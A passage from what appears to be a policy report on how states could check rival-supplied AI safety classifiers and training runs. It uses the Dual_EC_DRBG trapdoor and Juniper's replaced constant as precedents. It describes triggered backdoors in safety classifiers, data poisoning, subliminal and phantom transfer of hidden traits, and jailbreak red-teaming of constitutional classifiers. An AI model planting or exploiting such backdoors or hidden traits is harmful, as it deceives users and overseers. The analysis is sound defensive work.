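The simulated attackers were outsiders who could influence only a small part of the training data. A supplying state controls all of it and could presumably do at least as well.

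Classifiers take little compute to run, so an inspector could search for such a concept by testing many candidates. The inspector could take 100 requests that the classifier normally blocks, rewrite each one 500 times to mention a different subject, and check whether the detection rate collapses for any subject. This search of 50,000 short queries would probably expose a broad concept like Harry Potter, but it would miss a trigger that is not on the list.

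### Running two classifiers together

A receiving state could also run the rival's classifier next to one of its own. The result would depend on the rule for handling disagreements between them, and the table shows two possible rules. The foreign classifier's miss rates come from the Harry Potter test. The domestic one is assumed to be weaker, missing 20% of harmful requests. Both wrongly block 3.2% of harmless requests, the top of the range that Huang and colleagues measured for a clean classifier (0.8% to 3.2%). The combined figures assume that the two classifiers err independently.

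| Arrangement | Ordinary harmful requests missed | Harmful requests with the trigger missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign classifier alone | 6% | 87% | 3.2% |
| Domestic classifier alone | 20% | 20% | 3.2% |
| Block if either objects | 1.2% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| Block only if both object | 24.8% | 89.6% | 0.1% |

Blocking a request only when both classifiers flag it would be a serious mistake, because the foreign classifier could then let through requests that the domestic one flagged. If the state instead blocks a request when either classifier flags it, the foreign classifier can only add blocks. The pair will then miss no more harmful requests than the domestic classifier would alone, regardless of these particular numbers and however badly the supplier has sabotaged its classifier. The state gets most of the benefit of the rival's tool on ordinary requests without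 having to trust it on the others.

In practice the benefit would be smaller than 1.2% suggests, because classifiers trained on similar text tend to miss the same things, such as the Taiwanese slang that defeated Llama Guard. If the domestic classifier also missed everything the foreign one missed, the pair would miss 6% of ordinary harmful requests. A domestic classifier that engineers had adapted from the foreign one, or trained on its outputs, might also share its backdoor, and would then add very little protection.

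Adding the foreign classifier would nearly double the false alarms, blocking about 31,000 of every million harmless requests on top of the 32,000 that the domestic one already blocks. If staff spent a minute checking each additional block, a service with a million requests a day would need about 65 full-time reviewers. At the lower false-alarm rate of 0.8%, it would need about 17. The state would also adopt the supplier's standard of what is harmful, such as Qwen3Guard's strictness about politics. It could ignore the foreign classifier's blocks on political requests, but then only the domestic classifier would screen a harmful request disguised as a political question.

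The state could start by having the foreign classifier label requests without blocking any. Analysts would collect the requests that the domestic classifier blocked and the foreign one passed, discard the false alarms, and group the rest by subject. In the Harry Potter example, the foreign classifier would pass about 6% of the ordinary harmful requests that the domestic one blocked and about 87% of those that mentioned Harry Potter. A gap that large would stand out after a few dozen requests, but only once somebody had started using the trigger.

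## The Dual_EC_DRBG standard and its suspected trapdoor

Even a state that builds its own classifier from a rival's published method has to worry about a weakness that only the method's author knows about. Cryptographers suspect such a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and promoted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the American government, approved the method in 2006. Anyone could read the whole method, including two fixed values, P and Q, but the NSA kept secret how it had chosen them.

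### Why encryption needs random numbers

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use random numbers to make the key that encrypts their messages. They also send some random numbers openly, so that no two connections are the same.

A computer collects a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events and uses a generator to produce many more random-looking numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number, its state. Each time a program requests a random number, the generator calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later outputs, including future keys. Eavesdroppers see the outputs that the computer sends openly, so working back from an output to the state must be practically impossible.

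### The trapdoor in small numbers

Dual_EC_DRBG does arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation cryptographers often use, but small whole numbers are enough to show how the trapdoor works. The example below is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. For instance, 5² is 25, which becomes 2.

Suppose the designer chooses Q = 5 and a secret number d = 3. P is then 5³ = 125, which becomes 10. The designer publishes P and Q but not d. The generator raises Q to the power of its state to get an output, and raises P to the same power to get its next state.

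| Step | State | Output | Next state | What an eavesdropper who knows d can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5⁷ = 17, sent openly | 10⁷ = 14 | See 17 and calculate 17³ = 14, the next state |
| 2 | 14 | 5¹⁴ = 13, used as a secret key | 10¹⁴ = 12 | Calculate 5¹⁴ = 13, the key |
| 3 | 12 | 5¹² = 18, used as another key | 10¹² = 13 | Calculate 5¹² = 18, the other key |

The eavesdropper needs only the first output. This works because 17 is 5⁷, so 17³ = (5⁷)³ = (5³)⁷ = 10⁷, which is the next state.

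With numbers this small, anyone can find d by trying 5¹, 5² and 5³ until the answer is 10. On the real curve, d could be any of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, and the fastest known method for ordinary computers would take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far too many to carry out. The designer avoids this search by choosing d first and calculating a point from it.

The notation sQ means the point Q added to itself s times under the curve's rule for adding points. The output comes from the x-coordinate of sQ, and the next state is the x-coordinate of sP. Someone who knows the d for which P = dQ can multiply the output point by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

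The generator discards 16 of the 256 bits before releasing an output, but this hardly slows an attacker. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page on a research site about the generator, explains that there are at most 65,536 ways to fill in the missing bits, and only about half of them give a point on the curve. The attacker tries each of these points and keeps the one that predicts the next output.

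Some d connects any two points on this curve, so its existence is not suspicious in itself. The danger is that somebody knows it.

### How the NSA's points became a standard

Kelsey (2013) reports in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the points ultimately came from designers at the NSA. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, was one of the standard's two listed authors, but he depended on the NSA for the difficult mathematics. In an internal draft about the generator's security, he wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from someone who understood the subject, such as "one of the NSA guys".

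In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces Johnson's reply that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key would be the secret needed to use the trapdoor. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way to generate Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said that he had not understood why this was significant.

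The United States also got the generator into an international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved a draft on random numbers that did not include the generator. The US delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included it. ISO published a standard with the generator in 2005.

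By then several people had noticed the problem. Two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company, had applied that January for a patent on ways to use or avoid the trapdoor. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the American committee working on the method. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification, and NIST kept the points.

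Academics also found in 2006 that the generator's outputs were not quite random. The obvious remedy was to discard many more bits from each output. This would also have closed the trapdoor, because an attacker would have had too many possible values for the missing bits to try. NIST approved the generator without this change.

### The 2007 warning and the withdrawal

Dan Shumow and Ferguson made the problem widely known with a short conference talk in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They had tested the attack with a Q whose secret number, d, they knew, and 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They did not know how the designer had chosen Q, so they could not tell whether the designer knew d.

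Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances and pointed out that it was too slow for anyone to want. NIST wrote to him saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it left the generator in the standard.

Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC_DRBG, but NIST's own records showed that dozens of commercial encryption libraries offered it, and the American company RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE product. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the generator's weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its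 products.

Within days of the first reports, NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard. In its history of the standard, NIST says that new parameters might have solved the problem but that the public no longer had confidence in the generator.

Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several colleagues have since shown that the attack works on real encryption software. They put points for which they knew the secret number d into four encryption libraries. With a 16-processor cluster, they broke a connection that used one version of RSA's software in less than three seconds. Breaking one that used Microsoft's software took about three hours.

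### What the NSA intended

The public record is fairly clear that the NSA supplied the points, would not reveal how it had made them, and, according to Johnson's email, vetoed an alternative. Leaked budget documents also show that the agency sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", as Menn (2017) reported in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*.

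The claim that the NSA kept d is an inference. Nobody has published d, and no public document shows the agency using it. Project Bullrun leaves open whether the NSA created the generator with a back door.

Two later developments strengthen the suspicion. In 2007 NIST revised the generator to update its state one extra time after each request. The official reason was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the state, but the change also made the trapdoor work in cases where it had previously failed. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given the same protection without helping an attacker. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to let computers send more random data unencrypted when setting up an encrypted connection. This would have reduced the work of a typical attack from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity",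 which the proposal did not define.

Former and serving NSA officials have given a more innocent explanation. Richard George, a former technical director of the agency's defensive arm, said in 2014 that he had wanted the generator for the NSA's own use and that everyone else could choose their own parameters. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, wrote that the agency had made its points to protect Defense Department users, in a passage quoted on a tutorial page also called *Dual EC*. This would explain why the NSA wanted its points in the standard as an option, but not why Johnson could not discuss an alternative, or why the NSA would pay RSA to make such a slow generator the default for RSA's customers. The inference that the agency kept d is therefore strong, though not proven.

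### Choosing the constants in public

NIST could have removed the suspicion without knowing what the NSA had done. The Certicom patent application described how to choose Q so that nobody would know d:

1. Choose a seed, such as a sentence, and publish it.
2. Calculate the seed's hash, which nobody can steer towards a chosen value.
3. Use the hash as the x-coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, change the seed in a way agreed beforehand and try again.
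4. Let anyone repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same Q.

A dishonest designer has to choose d first and calculate a point from it. Here the hash determines Q, so although d still exists, the designer would have to work backwards from Q to find it. That would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is impossible in practice.

P must also come from a hash, or be a point that everyone had already agreed on. Otherwise, even if the hash gave Q = 5 in the small example, the designer could pick d = 3 and publish P = 10 as before.

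A designer could also try a million seeds and publish the most convenient one. This would not help with Dual_EC_DRBG, because the designer would still not know d for any of them. It could help with another method if one seed in a million produced a weakness that only the designer could recognise. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing on the procedure first and taking the seed from a later public lottery draw, or by generating it together, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggested for the random numbers in AI training.

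NIST included a way to generate alternative points in an appendix to the standard, but it recommended the NSA's points "to avoid using potentially weak points". It also required them in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for encryption products. Companies that wanted to sell encryption to the US government therefore had a strong reason to keep points they could not check. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, later listed generating new curves as a remedy but noted that doing so was incompatible with the federal specifications. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used verifiably random points.

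### Juniper's replaced constant

Juniper Networks, an American company, did use its own Q. In 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the software in its NetScreen devices, which organisations use for encrypted VPN connections to their networks. In 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper said that the generator was safe in its products because they used a different Q and a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it.

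Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered Juniper's software and found that the second generator never ran. It shared a counter with another part of the program, which set the counter so high that the generator was skipped. Eavesdroppers could therefore see the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper had also lengthened the random numbers that its devices sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, which was enough for the attack. The laboratory that certified the software had missed the fault.

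In 2012 an intruder replaced Q in Juniper's source code with a different point. The only other change was to the expected answer in a self-test. Anyone who knew the d for the new Q could then decrypt VPN traffic from Juniper's devices, including traffic from the US government agencies that used them. Juniper distributed the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorised code during an internal review.

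Bloomberg News reported in 2021, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation, that the intruders were hackers linked to the Chinese government. If so, an American agency's design gave a rival state a convenient way to spy on American networks. The intruders could use the trapdoor already in the design by replacing the constant, whereas adding a new one would have required much larger changes.

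No test of the random numbers could have revealed the change, because the output looked just as random with the new Q as with the old one. Comparing Q with its value in an earlier version would have revealed it immediately, but someone would first have had to know that Q mattered.

Juniper's first repair was to restore its old Q. It has never explained how it generated that Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anybody knows the d for it either. A receiving state that replaced a rival's constant in the same way would still be at risk, because one of its own engineers could choose d first, derive Q from it, and then read the state's traffic. The state therefore needs a public procedure for generating even its own constants.

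### Simon and Speck at the ISO

The Snowden reports also damaged a later NSA proposal. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers (methods of encrypting data) for small devices such as radio tags. The United States proposed them as an ISO standard the following year. Some delegates feared that the NSA knew a way to break the ciphers that nobody else had found. Unlike Dual_EC_DRBG, the ciphers contain no known pair of constants that could hide a key.

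Much of the opposition came from American allies. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn. A German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, asked how companies and citizens could rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO standards only a few years earlier. Chris Mitchell of the British delegation supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, though he also thought that US government participants had lost people's trust.

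The critics wanted a design rationale, which cipher designers normally publish to explain their choices and describe the attacks they tried. Delegates particularly wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds, the repeated steps in which a cipher scrambles the data. More rounds make a cipher slower but harder to break, so a designer with a secret attack could set the number just low enough for that attack to work.

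At a meeting in Jaipur in 2015, one of the NSA's designers argued that providing a rationale was not their job. The agency changed its position in 2017 and published Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues' *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK*. The designers wrote that every version had a security margin of more than 25%, meaning that the best known attacks left more than a quarter of the rounds unbroken. Using other figures in the same document, ISO experts calculated margins of 12.5% to 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for Speck. The designers then halved one of their estimates of what an attacker could achieve, saying that the original had been very conservative.

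The designers did not explain in detail how they had reached their numbers. At a meeting in Berlin that October, they also refused to say whether the NSA knew of any attacks that academics had not published.

In early 2017 the proposal fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. It narrowly passed a second ballot after the NSA dropped the smaller versions, but got only 14 votes to 8 in a third. The committee cancelled it in April 2018, but said the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

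The NSA responded in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. An agency with a secret attack would presumably say the same, so the denial could not persuade anyone who already distrusted the NSA. The agency also cited more than 70 outside analyses. These are better evidence because academics were free to publish any attack they found, but they might have missed something the NSA had found. A different ISO standard, for radio tags, adopted both ciphers that November, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

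### Explaining a choice or replacing it

An unexplained choice can be innocent. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM develop DES, an American encryption standard, and the designers did not say how they had chosen its substitution tables, which replace one group of bits with another. Many people suspected a trapdoor. In 1990 academics published a powerful new kind of attack, which the tables resisted unusually well. IBM later revealed that its designers had known of the attack all along and kept it secret at the NSA's request. For more than a decade, outsiders could not tell that the tables had made the cipher stronger.

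A state that wants to use a rival's published method should therefore identify every choice the author could have made differently, and for each one either get a reason its own experts can check or make the choice again itself. AES, the successor to DES, shows that good reasons can persuade even a demanding user. Two Belgian cryptographers designed it and explained their choices in an open competition, and the NSA now uses it as the standard for the US government's national security systems, according to *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs*.

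A design choice is easy to replace when each computer can make it separately. A government could have run Dual_EC_DRBG with its own publicly generated points and still communicated normally with everyone else, because communication does not depend on how each computer generates its random numbers. Changing a cipher is harder. A state that distrusted the number of rounds in Speck could add more, but its devices could then exchange encrypted messages only with devices that had made the same change.

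## Rebuilding a rival's safety method at home

A state that receives a rival's safety classifier is free to rebuild it at home, because the classifier only has to work with the model it guards. A state that alters a rival's cipher, by contrast, can no longer exchange messages with everyone else. To rebuild the classifier, the receiving state can repeat the supplier's training run and compare the results, which tests whether the supplier described the training honestly. Or it can make its own version from the published idea alone, without running the supplier's weights.

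### Why identical runs give different models

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the computer processes a batch of text, calculates how to adjust every weight, and applies the adjustments. Two runs normally end with different weights, even when they use the same text, code and settings.

A model retrained at home can end up with different weights from the rival's original, partly because the chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The order matters because computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the split depends on the type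 of chip and on how many chips share the work. The resulting rounding differences slightly change the weights in one training step, and the next step starts from those weights, so the differences can grow.

Lower-precision number formats make this worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) spread a Qwen model across four chips instead of two. This changed 18 times as many of its word predictions in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one.

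Processors also differ in how they round numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, and Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed, the number that starts a random number generator, produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip.

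These differences are especially awkward for the United States and China, because export controls have pushed Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting variation in models' outputs across three Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910.

### Getting the same result on different chips

Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn made every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, also imposes one rounding rule and calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. They put the training text in a fixed order that does not depend on the number of chips used. They used this setup to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 Nvidia H100 chips over 29.5 days.

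Standard software trained the same design 5.2 to 6.8 times faster than RepOps, depending on the number of chips. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B learned from a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Rhyner and colleagues found an approach that takes less computation. It avoids rounding inside the sums, so the order of addition no longer matters. Numbers in the 4-bit format are so simple that ordinary chips already add most of them exactly. CertiSum checks which sums are certain to be exact and recalculates the others. In 200-step runs, an 8-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. At the larger input sizes tested, training steps took 12% to 61% longer than without the method. But 200 steps is a very short run compared with the 80,957 that OPEN-1B took.

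With exact sums, a receiving state could also write its own software and still expect to match the supplier's result, because an exact sum has only one correct answer. By contrast, RepOps is proprietary, so anyone who uses it to check Gensyn's model has to trust Gensyn's library.

Neither group reports a match on Huawei's chips. Gensyn's checking tool runs on ordinary processors, which a Chinese auditor could use instead, but checking would be much slower.

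Aligned weights are harder to reproduce than those of OPEN-1B, which went through only the first stage of training, on general text. Alignment usually adds reinforcement learning on answers the model generates itself, so anyone repeating the run has to reproduce those answers as well as the training arithmetic. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made a model's answers identical however many chips shared the work, and matched the software that generates the answers to the software that trains on them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) got identical results from one common component of language models on three generations of Nvidia chips. Nobody seems to have combined these methods and repeated a large aligned model's training exactly.

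### Checking a training transcript

A training transcript is a record of a run. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that a developer could use one to prove which data had produced a model. The checkpoints divide the run into segments, and the receiver can check each segment separately:

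1. The supplier publishes the transcript, with a hash of every checkpoint.
2. The receiver loads one checkpoint, including the running averages that the training program uses to decide the next adjustments.
3. It trains the model on the data listed for that segment.
4. It compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. It does the same for other segments, and confirms that each one starts from exactly the weights with which the previous one ended.

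In ordinary training, the receiver has to tolerate small differences in step 4, and a supplier could try to hide a change within that tolerance. If training is exactly reproducible, the receiver can require identical hashes, which leaves no tolerance to exploit. Reproducible builds serve the same purpose for software. Gensyn published a hash for each step of OPEN-1B's training and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Its own run stopped and restarted several times, and the hashes matched wherever steps overlapped.

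Random checks are a weak defence against a careful saboteur. If a supplier had falsified 1% of the training steps, an auditor who replayed 300 steps at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. But a saboteur needs only one false step, in which it swaps the honest weights for weights with a backdoor, and the auditor would then have less than a 0.4% chance of finding it. The auditor should also check the last few steps, since a saboteur would not want later training to weaken the backdoor, but only checking every step rules out a swap.

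Donaghy and colleagues suggest dividing that work among many volunteers. A state could also do it alone. At the speed they measured, one server with eight H100s would need nearly four months to replay the whole run. The segments do not depend on each other, so a hundred such servers could finish in a little over a day.

A complete match proves that the published data and code produced the model, but not that the 332 million documents in OPEN-1B's training mix are clean. The documents come from four public collections, so a receiver could download its own copies and confirm that Gensyn had added nothing. Someone else could still have poisoned the collections. Repeating the training exactly would also reproduce any backdoor hidden in the starting random numbers, and the undetectability theorems show that such backdoors are possible in some simple models. OPEN-1B's random numbers all come from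 the seed 42, which leaves a supplier much less room for tampering than a long list of unexplained numbers would.

### What fully open models publish, and what repetition costs

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines a trained model: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the versions of all the software, and the hardware. Developers of open-weight models typically publish few of these. Fully open models come with nearly all of them, and the best known include OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone who followed the recipe for OLMo or Apertus would get a similar but not identical model.

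Some developers cannot legally publish their training data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard, therefore accepts instead a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That may be adequate for research, but it offers little protection against sabotage, because a description of billions of documents could easily leave out 250 poisoned ones.

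Repeating a training run costs far more for larger models. OPEN-1B's run used about 34,000 chip-hours, or $68,000 if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The Allen Institute estimated that its largest OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took 1,024 H100s about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at the same price. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 1,600 times as much arithmetic as OPEN-1B's, and the developers used Switzerland's national supercomputer. A state that wanted an exact match would also have to pay for the slower arithmetic, and the supplier would have had to use it in the original run.

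Many researchers accept a weaker standard. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, count a repeat as successful if the new model performs about as well on the reported benchmarks. This is sensible for science, but benchmarks do not contain the trigger, so one of two models with equal scores could still carry the sabotage the receiver fears.

A rebuilt model that is only similar to the supplier's is still useful if the receiver deploys it and discards the supplier's. The rebuilt model won't contain anything the supplier wrote directly into the original's weights, but the effects of poisoned documents would carry over because the receiver would have trained on them too.

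### Constitutional classifiers from the paper alone

A receiver that takes only the idea can leave the supplier's data behind as well. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good test, because the company has published the method in some detail but not the weights. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe it as follows:

1. Write the rules. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks requests about buying restricted chemicals and allows questions about school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifier would refuse too much.
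2. Generate examples. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions and answers on every subject in the rules. Another model removes any refusals that slip through.
3. Vary the examples. Models translate and paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Train. Engineers fine-tune one language model to judge questions and another to judge answers as they appear, so that the system can stop an answer halfway. They add harmless text to reduce false alarms.
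5. Test. People and programs try to get past the classifiers, and the engineers set the thresholds for blocking.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and paid out $95,000 in rewards. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. But the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Those attempts were automated, so the improved version had not faced the same human attackers.

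A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original design was vulnerable because it judged questions and answers separately. Testers found 13 serious ways past it, four of which worked on every target question. Anthropic's new design reads the question and answer together. After further changes, it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the first classifier of this kind. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

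This history shows that a published method can be dangerous even without sabotage. For a time, Anthropic knew of a flaw that a foreign laboratory working from the first paper would have missed. Nobody had planted the flaw, and there was no secret number to replace, as there was in Dual_EC_DRBG. The laboratory's only remedy would have been to attack its own classifier as hard as Anthropic had attacked the original. The first paper also left out some details for security reasons, so anyone who follows it has to fill them in.

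### An outside version

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the first version of the method with openly available weights. Its developers work at Astroware AI, an American company, and the Karunya Institute in India. They wrote their own rules, with 2,940 subcategories, and generated about 1.26 million examples from them. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary, so the classifier can't rely on alarming words alone to tell them apart. For example, planning an arson attack is paired with investigating one.

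Training was cheap. The smaller of the two classifiers, with 0.8 billion parameters, took eight hours on two H100s, and the larger took 31. At $2 per GPU-hour, the smaller run would cost $32, though generating the training examples must have cost far more. Across seven public tests, the smaller classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score, which combines missed prompts and false alarms, was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open classifiers.

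These results are encouraging but do not show that HaloGuard is as good as Anthropic's system. HaloGuard reads only the user's prompt, not the model's answer, and doing well on public test sets is easier than withstanding hundreds of people trying to break a system for rewards. HaloGuard's training material also drew on the training portions of some of the same test sets.

The developers first translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat foreign scripts as dangerous. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. They fixed this by translating the harmless examples too.

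HaloGuard re-derives Anthropic's idea, but it does not meet the strict definition of an independent re-derivation because several steps used other companies' models and data.

| Step | How a supplier's material could enter | What HaloGuard used |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Copying the supplier's list along with its gaps | Its own rules |
| Generate examples | Letting the supplier's model write them | Language models imitating the style of public safety datasets |
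| Vary the examples | Letting the supplier's model translate them | Qwen, gpt-oss and Grok models |
| Train | Starting from the supplier's weights | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Test | Relying on the supplier's questions or grader | Seven public test sets |

Qwen models translated roughly a quarter of the records, and the classifier began as a Qwen model. An American agency that distrusted Alibaba would have good reason to worry about both the translations and the classifier. A Chinese ministry could repeat the process with Chinese models at every step and have Anthropic's method without any American weights or data.

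### The reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

American researchers have already rebuilt a Chinese training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described how it had trained the model, but did not release the training data or code. The central idea was to give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and reward it for getting them right.

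Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model. Their project, TinyZero, used about $30 of computing to teach the model an arithmetic game. Hugging Face started a larger project, Open R1, to rebuild the missing data and code in public. By May the project had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched a DeepSeek model of the same size.

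TinyZero and Open R1 both took shortcuts that a suspicious government could not accept. Both started from Qwen weights, and Open R1's model learned from about 350,000 solutions that R1 had generated. Neither project repeated the reinforcement learning on a model close to the size of the full R1.

Later in 2025, the Allen Institute came closer to independence with RL-Zero, a version of OLMo 3 made by applying this kind of reinforcement learning directly to the institute's own 7-billion-parameter base model. One country can evidently use the other's recipe without its weights. Open R1 used R1's solutions because that was the quickest way to a good model, and a state in a hurry would be tempted to do the same.

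### Hidden traits in a rival's data

Text written by a rival's model can look harmless and still change a model that learns from it. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on them. After this training, the student was much more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

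The effect seemed to require that teacher and student share a base model. It almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. If that condition always held, a receiving state with its own base model could safely train it on a rival's text.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile even with a shared base model. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves about 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. This is reassuring for a project like HaloGuard, which trained all its weights. But the original study also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

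Later work found that the teacher and student need not share a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a hidden preference for a subject such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had them answer ordinary questions. Students from other model families picked up the preference even after the researchers had filtered out every visible reference to the subject. When asked to name their favourites, three students trained on the Reagan data chose him 6%, 74% and 96% of the time, while students trained on clean data never did.

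The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the effect. One was a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and another had a different model rewrite every answer. They could also make the preference appear only after a password. Questioning the finished models sometimes exposed the tampering, but less often when there was a password.

The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples in the data, not on their number. Mixing in enough clean data should therefore weaken such a hidden preference, but it would do much less against backdoors like those of Souly and colleagues, which depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents. A receiver cannot rely on screening a rival's data, or mixing it with data of its own, to make it safe.

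Backdoors already in a teacher model are a separate worry. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier kinds of backdoor did not pass to student models trained on clean questions, but one designed to transfer worked up to about 60% of the time.

None of these studies planted a blind spot in a safety classifier. A fondness for Ronald Reagan is also a much simpler trait than a rule for letting certain requests through. Even so, rebuilding the method at home does not remove the risk if the rival's model writes the training examples.

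Lin and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on text from someone else's model can count as independent. They suspect it matters whether the outside model supplied a fixed dataset once or has to stay available throughout training. That distinction helps a state worried about losing access but not one worried about sabotage, because even a single dataset can carry a hidden trait.

### Which inputs must be the receiver's own

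The base model has to come from the receiver or from a country it trusts. A classifier can be small, which makes this requirement easier to meet. Lin and colleagues trained a competitive model for ranking search results from scratch, mostly on a handful of chips. OPEN-1B has twice as many parameters as the smaller HaloGuard, and its training run would cost less than many government software contracts. It is not known whether such a lightly trained base would make as good a classifier as Qwen3.5, because nobody has published the comparison.

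The same applies to every model that writes, translates, labels or filters the examples. This requirement is the easiest to overlook because these models leave no code or weights in the finished classifier. A state without a good language model of its own could have people write the examples. Chunghwa Telecom's researchers needed only about a thousand samples to adapt Llama Guard to Taiwan, though a classifier built from scratch would need many more.

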